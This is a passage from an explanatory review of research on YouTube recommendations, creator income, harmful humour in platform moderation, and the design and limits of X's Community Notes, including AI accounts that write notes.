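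The researchers present their work as descriptive and do not claim to prove cause. This matters for their finding that YouTube favoured popular videos, because they looked up view counts in February 2021, ten months after data collection ended. By then, the recommendations themselves could have brought in some of the views.

### Do recommendations radicalise viewers?

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues cite research on both sides of this question. A 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues supports the view that recommendations can lead people through increasingly extreme material. The same year, Ledwich and Zaitsev found that people reach far-right videos mostly through their own searches and less through recommendations. The "up next" data cannot settle the disagreement because they record what YouTube offered, not what people chose to watch. Rogan's rise could reflect a drift towards anti-feminist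 videos or towards very large channels of any kind.

*(Un)founded fear towards the algorithm*, a later study by researchers in Spain, tested the drift more directly. The researchers searched for seven terms, including "Vox" (a far-right party), "feminismo" and "COVID", and let YouTube play up to 100 videos in a row, both without an account and with a new one. They then measured how much the emotional tone of each video's subtitles differed from the first video's. Later videos differed somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.32, but the pattern varied by topic. It was clearest for "Vox" and also appeared for national politics and, less consistently, COVID. Videos following the search for the war in Ukraine ended up being mostly relaxing music.

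This is modest evidence that recommendations become more polarised on some political subjects. The measure is crude because a change of subject can change a video's tone without making it more extreme. A new account has no viewing history, so the study provides little evidence about people who already watch extreme videos regularly. Both studies are consistent with recommendations that drift, but not reliably in one political direction.

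The "up next" results describe YouTube in the spring of 2020, and the company has repeatedly changed its system. More recent evidence on trusted sources comes from search, so it cannot show whether "up next" still treats news in the same way. In *Los Trusted Media en YouTube*, Padilla, Coromina and Prado (2025) found that public broadcasters made up only 3.7% of the channels in search results and did not rank higher than others. YouTube nevertheless selected proportionally more of their videos, and these reappeared more often, much as news channels kept returning for "coronavirus" in 2020. These findings contrast with the search results of 2016, when YouTube's own stars did better than established media, though the two studies used different searches.

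### Creators and their income

Rankings matter to creators because visibility brings income. In *Mapping YouTube* (2020), Rieder, Coromina and Matamoros-Fernández analysed more than 36 million channels by size, subject and country to see how unequal that visibility is. Their program found channels by following subscriptions and the links channels use to feature one another. Only 153,770 of the channels, about 0.4%, had more than 100,000 subscribers, according to their conference paper *Follow the Money* (2020). The true share is probably smaller, since this method misses channels that nobody links to, and few of those are likely to be large.

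The researchers, joined by Erik Borra, then studied how the largest channels make money. YouTube's data interface does not show what a channel earns from ads, so they examined the links in 137 million video descriptions. These lead to online shops, to products on which the creator earns a commission, and to services such as Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Creators had good reason to look for other income, because in 2017 advertisers withdrew from YouTube after finding their ads on videos promoting terrorism and hate speech, and the company then stopped many videos from earning ad revenue.

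*Making a Living in the Creator Economy* (2023) reports that these links became more important over time and that their use varied with a channel's size, subject and location. It also argues that YouTube thrives on the economic pressure it puts on creators. The links are good evidence that creators were looking for income elsewhere, but they do not show how much creators earned. The sample also leaves out creators with smaller audiences, who may be under the most pressure.

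Outside income can also weaken a platform's control over what creators say. Rieder and colleagues noted that *The Rubin Report*, the talk show whose interview with Yiannopoulos topped the "gamergate" results, was receiving US$24,263 a month from Patreon supporters in early 2017. This is a complication for critics of platformed racism, because a channel may still have a reason to continue after its advertisements are removed.

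Some creators look for attention on other platforms. Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Alpert (2024), in *Acting like a bot as a defiance of platform power*, studied how people shared YouTube videos on Twitter between February and May 2020. They found YouTubers behaving like bots, the automated accounts that platforms often treat as inauthentic. During the pandemic, platforms relied more on automated moderation and introduced new rules on acceptable conduct. The researchers argue that such measures may make it harder for new creators to become visible, and they interpret the bot-like behaviour as defiance of the platforms' power to decide what counts as authentic. This interpretation is open to question because someone who only wants more views might behave the same way.

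Authentic and inauthentic conduct have since become harder to distinguish. In September 2026, Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* reported that YouTube had acted against accounts where actors posed as independent political commentators, many of them reading AI-written scripts. A rule against automated accounts would not obviously cover these videos, because a real person appears in them.

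### From YouTube to TikTok

In 2026, the Australian TikTok project found a mix of personalisation and standardisation, similar to the way YouTube varies the videos it shows but returns to the same channels. Comparing TikTok's generic feed with the data that volunteers donate could help separate what the app shows almost everyone from what it selects for a particular person.

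## Harmful humour and the limits of Community Notes

The Spanish far-right images of Muslims benefited from Facebook's leniency towards jokes. In their 2023 article on humour, which drew on Facebook-funded research, Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues argue that platforms should treat lawful jokes about historically marginalised people as a safety risk when the jokes undermine those people's assurance of equal status in the community. They count anyone who shares such a joke as a speaker, along with the person who made it.

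They avoid the term "hate speech" because readers tend to associate it with illegal speech. They also prefer "historically marginalised" to the legal term "protected groups", since some people face long-standing discrimination that their country's law does not recognise.

### How a lawful joke can harm

Liberal theories of free speech define harm narrowly. John Stuart Mill thought society could restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and he counted very little speech as harmful beyond incitement and defamation. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and dealt with some racist jokes under a separate principle about offence. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues object that both focus on individual acts and overlook the inequality surrounding those acts.

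They argue that demeaning jokes harm individuals cumulatively. One joke may do little to the person who hears it, but people from marginalised groups hear many, often with the same stereotype. Such jokes can also harm society by making discrimination seem normal. They cite psychological research suggesting that demeaning humour increases tolerance of discrimination and violence against the targeted group. This harm does not depend on the speaker's intent or on whether the person targeted feels upset.

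They compare harmful humour with pollution, whose effects build up over time and fall on many people, so an injury is hard to trace to one source. The comparison explains why they do not ask for proof that a particular joke caused a particular harm. But regulators can measure a pollutant's concentration in a river, and the authors offer no comparable measure for jokes.

They suggest that platforms judge the risk by considering positionality, meaning a speaker's place in relations of power. They take the idea from the feminist philosopher Linda Alcoff, who compares a person's position to a chess pawn's, which is strong or weak depending on the other pieces. Alcoff also asks about the "discursive context", the related statements and practices around a remark. A moderator using this approach would ask who is joking about whom, what history the stereotype has, and what is happening to the group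 at the time.

### Blackface on YouTube and the Serena Williams cartoon

In 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the YouTube stars Shane Dawson and Jenna Marbles apologised for old videos. Dawson had performed in blackface, and Marbles had parodied the Trinidadian-born rapper Nicki Minaj. These cases are fairly clear because the performers were white, their targets were Black, and blackface has a long history as racist entertainment. Facebook banned blackface that year, but YouTube had no specific rule against it. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues argue that public pressure happened to resolve this case and that a clear policy would have let YouTube act in others.

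The second example, a 2018 drawing by the Australian cartoonist Mark Knight, is harder. It shows Serena Williams losing her temper with the umpire in the US Open final. The cartoon criticised a famous athlete's conduct, but it also resembled racist caricatures from the Jim Crow era and used the stereotype of the angry Black woman. The authors say the cartoon punches up and down at once, and they class it as legal but harmful. Positionality helps to explain what is wrong with the drawing, but it does not settle how much weight a moderator should give the stereotype against the public's interest in criticising a celebrity, or against the special protection that most democracies give journalists.

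### Anti-Asian memes on TikTok

In *Humor That Harms*, Matamoros-Fernández, Rodriguez and Wikström (2022) collected 6,544 TikTok videos tagged #coronavirus from the first half of 2020, using a program that never logged in and so avoided personal recommendations. They kept the 1,286 videos that had a second relevant hashtag, such as #asian, #china, #funny or #australia. After excluding 305 videos in other languages, 90 that users had made private and 252 that were no longer available, they classified the remaining 639 by hand. They found racist stereotyping in 93, or about one in seven.

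Many of these videos presented Chinese people, or Asian people generally, as a source of infection. In some, people ran away after someone from China sneezed, or panicked over a parcel from China. One video, in which a person set the parcel on fire, received 34,000 likes. Others blamed the pandemic on Chinese people eating bats. The most popular example the researchers describe, with 425,000 likes, listed "Kung flu" among the names for the virus.

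Sound was important because TikTok's "Use This Sound" feature lets people reuse the audio from someone else's video in their own. One Asian creator made videos in an exaggerated accent, and white teenagers and children lip-synced to the recordings. A moderator who considered positionality would treat the copies differently from the original, although the researchers thought even the original arguably reinforced the stereotype. They doubted that most of the users intended any harm.

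The researchers chose hashtags likely to lead them to anti-Asian jokes, so the figure of one in seven does not describe TikTok as a whole. They did not study viewers, so they cannot show that the memes changed anyone's attitudes. The 2023 article later claimed that TikTok did nothing about these memes, but TikTok may have removed some of the 252 unavailable videos, and creators may have removed others.

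### Objections, and remedies short of removal

British civil liberties groups, including Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, warned that rules on "legal but harmful" content would curtail free speech, especially political dissent, and burden smaller companies. If parliament has not banned a statement, the government should not get companies to suppress it. The theory of harmful humour strengthens this worry, because under it a joke can be harmful without bad intent or an upset victim, and a company accused of hosting such jokes would struggle to disprove the charge. The UK government removed the provisions from its Online Safety Bill. The version before Parliament in January 2023 instead required companies to give users more control over what they saw.

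Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues reply that critics wrongly assume a platform must either leave a post up or take it down. It can also label the post, show it to fewer people, turn off sharing or publish educational material. This partly answers the objection, since a labelled post stays available, but it does not explain why a government should have any say over a lawful joke. Their better answer is the European Union's approach, which requires large platforms to assess risks and choose proportionate responses but does not prescribe what to do about each post. They admit that governments can do harm with such powers.

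They consider user controls a poor substitute because users have to protect themselves, and hiding racist jokes from their own feeds doesn't remove them from other people's.

Censorship of satire is a more practical danger. Anti-racist satire often repeats the words and images it attacks, so a moderator looking for stereotypes may remove it along with the racist material it criticises. The policy would then remove posts by some of the people it was supposed to protect. The authors take this seriously, and the QUT Digital Media Research Centre lists the mistaken removal of critical humour among the harms addressed by the wider research on humour. Milder remedies help most with this objection, because a satirist whose video is wrongly labelled still has an audience. But if a platform reduces the video's visibility, the satirist may never learn of the decision and so be unable to appeal, and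 the authors acknowledge that outsiders find such measures hard to check.

Their reply about remedies does not help with disagreement over who counts as marginalised. A platform has to decide this before it can label a joke or remove one. A group may be powerful in one country and persecuted in another, and one person may be privileged by race but not by gender. Moderators often do not know a speaker's race, sexuality or disability, and finding out could violate the speaker's privacy. Many people would also object on principle to rules that treat the same words differently depending on who said them.

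The authors propose consulting the people whom online abuse affects most, and having specialist moderators judge positionality case by case. Facebook showed that a company can make such distinctions when its "worst of the worst" project prioritised hate speech against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people over hate speech against men or white people. However, outsiders could not audit the results. The proposal for consultation also leaves open whom a company should consult.

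The DECRA project was meant to build on this work by studying humour that affects women's wellbeing. QUT's project page lists aims but no publications, so it offers no findings that might answer these objections. Matamoros-Fernández's study of Community Notes, with Nadia Jude, is her most direct test of a remedy short of removing content.

### How Community Notes chooses what to publish

Volunteers on X write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's makers explains that they wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful, and that a system that simply published the notes with the most votes would have been too easy to manipulate.

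They therefore used a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings, without asking about their politics. In simplified form, it treats a rating as a sum:

*rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The last term accounts for partisan agreement. If only people on one side like a note, their viewpoint explains the good ratings and the note's own helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when people on both sides like the note, because viewpoint cannot explain those ratings. X shows the note publicly once the score is high enough.

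### The study of notes on jokes

Matamoros-Fernández and Jude published their study in *New Media & Society* in 2025 and summarised it for a general audience that February. *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* (Jude and Matamoros-Fernández, 2025) describes how they examined the design of Community Notes and closely read public notes whose writers had classified a post as satirical. They chose humour because moderators struggle to distinguish false stories that use a joke to demean people from those that use one to make a political point.

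Community Notes volunteers mostly checked whether a post was true or false. This works badly for satire, where people say false things on purpose. Some of the posts mocked powerful people and others relied on racist or sexist stereotypes, but the volunteers corrected both kinds in the same way, without mentioning the wider point or the stereotype.

Volunteers also corrected harmless jokes. One post used an edited screenshot to claim that Elon Musk had changed the colour of the "like" button, a recurring online joke. Volunteers wrote four notes on it, and X published one. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández suggest that volunteers easily agree on such notes because the fakery is obvious and the subject is not politically divisive.

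X's form asked volunteers whether a post was misleading and, optionally, whether it could cause considerable or little harm. Even volunteers who answered the optional question did not discuss the harm in their notes. X removed that question in 2024.

A close reading can show how volunteers reason about jokes, but not how much of their work goes into harmless ones. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández also read only notes about satire, which made them more likely to find notes on harmless jokes. Their explanation for why these jokes receive notes is plausible, given how the algorithm works, but they present it as a hypothesis.

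Restoring the question about harm would probably not be enough. People disagree politically about whether a joke demeans women or immigrants, and the algorithm gives low scores to notes that divide people along political lines. A note explaining the harm in a racist joke might therefore be less likely to be published than one that only pointed out that the picture was fake.

Some volunteers use humour in their moderation work. *Community-led moderation in 'the ruins' of Twitter/X* (Kasianenko, Matamoros-Fernández and Boichak, 2025) examines NAFO, an online group that supports Ukraine by mocking Russian propaganda. The study draws on 24 interviews, more than four million tweets and 189 notes that mentioned the group. Members encouraged one another to write and rate notes, and sometimes used notes to ridicule pro-Russian accounts that had criticised NAFO. They also posted jokes to provoke opponents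 into breaking X's rules, then reported those who did. The researchers found that this work filled gaps in X's moderation but took a lot of time and emotional effort. The case also shows that volunteers can bring their own cause to a system meant to find common ground.

### Evidence for and against Community Notes

There is good evidence that notes work once they appear. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* analyses 237,180 sets of reposts. It finds that notes reduced the later spread of misleading posts by 61.2% on average and made users more likely to delete their misleading posts. Notes can also be accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 98% of them accurate.

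Most notes never appear, however, and those that do often appear after most of a post's viewers have already seen it. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández reported that the public saw fewer than 12.5% of submitted notes. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note.

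Requiring agreement also makes the system weakest on divisive subjects. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, along with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They trace the problem to the system's design, which holds back notes that lack support across political lines.

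In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false rumour from the 2026 race that one update to the count had contained no votes for a candidate. Official figures quickly disproved it and professional fact-checkers published corrections, but no note became visible. If volunteers could not get a note published on a question with such a clear factual answer, they are unlikely to do better when the question is whether a joke is harmful.

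Jude and Matamoros-Fernández point out that X cut its moderation staff while making Community Notes central to its approach to disinformation. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers with a similar system, and it relaxed its restrictions on hate speech at the same time. Defenders could argue that X built Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and that demeaning jokes are a matter for its rules on hateful conduct. This would be fair if the companies had kept strong moderation alongside the notes.

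Meta launched its version in the United States that April, using X's open-source algorithm. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board 1* (2025) reported that Meta had published only about 6% of submitted notes by September, and criticised the company for not releasing open data as X does. Meta's Oversight Board has warned that community notes could favour dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups and marginalise minorities, depending on how the system works in each place.

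Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, makes much the same criticism as Jude and Matamoros-Fernández. It told the board that Community Notes treats all posts equally, whereas fact-checkers can identify the claims most likely to cause harm. Fact-checkers have an interest in this argument, since Meta's change threatens their income. But the studies of speed and accuracy do not refute it, because readers of even a prompt and accurate note on a racist joke may learn only that someone edited the picture.

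### Her views on AI in moderation

Jude and Matamoros-Fernández want experts, AI and crowd workers to moderate together, with knowledge of the place and time in which people are posting, but they do not say how a platform should divide the work. Matamoros-Fernández's earlier articles suggest some limits on AI's role. In 2022, she and colleagues wrote that automated tools were especially bad at distinguishing humour that challenges power from humour that harms, and that human reviewers could supply the missing context. The 2023 article suggests that platforms audit their automated systems for mistakes that affect marginalised people. These works treat AI as a moderation tool and do not discuss generative AI or risks from more advanced systems.

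Other researchers have also proposed a mixed approach, including Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. X has since added AI to Community Notes in a more limited way. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X introduced AI accounts that write notes in late 2025, and 27 had enrolled by the time of the study. Human volunteers rate these notes like any others. AI writers may produce notes faster, but a note explaining why a joke is racist would still need approval from people who disagree about racism.
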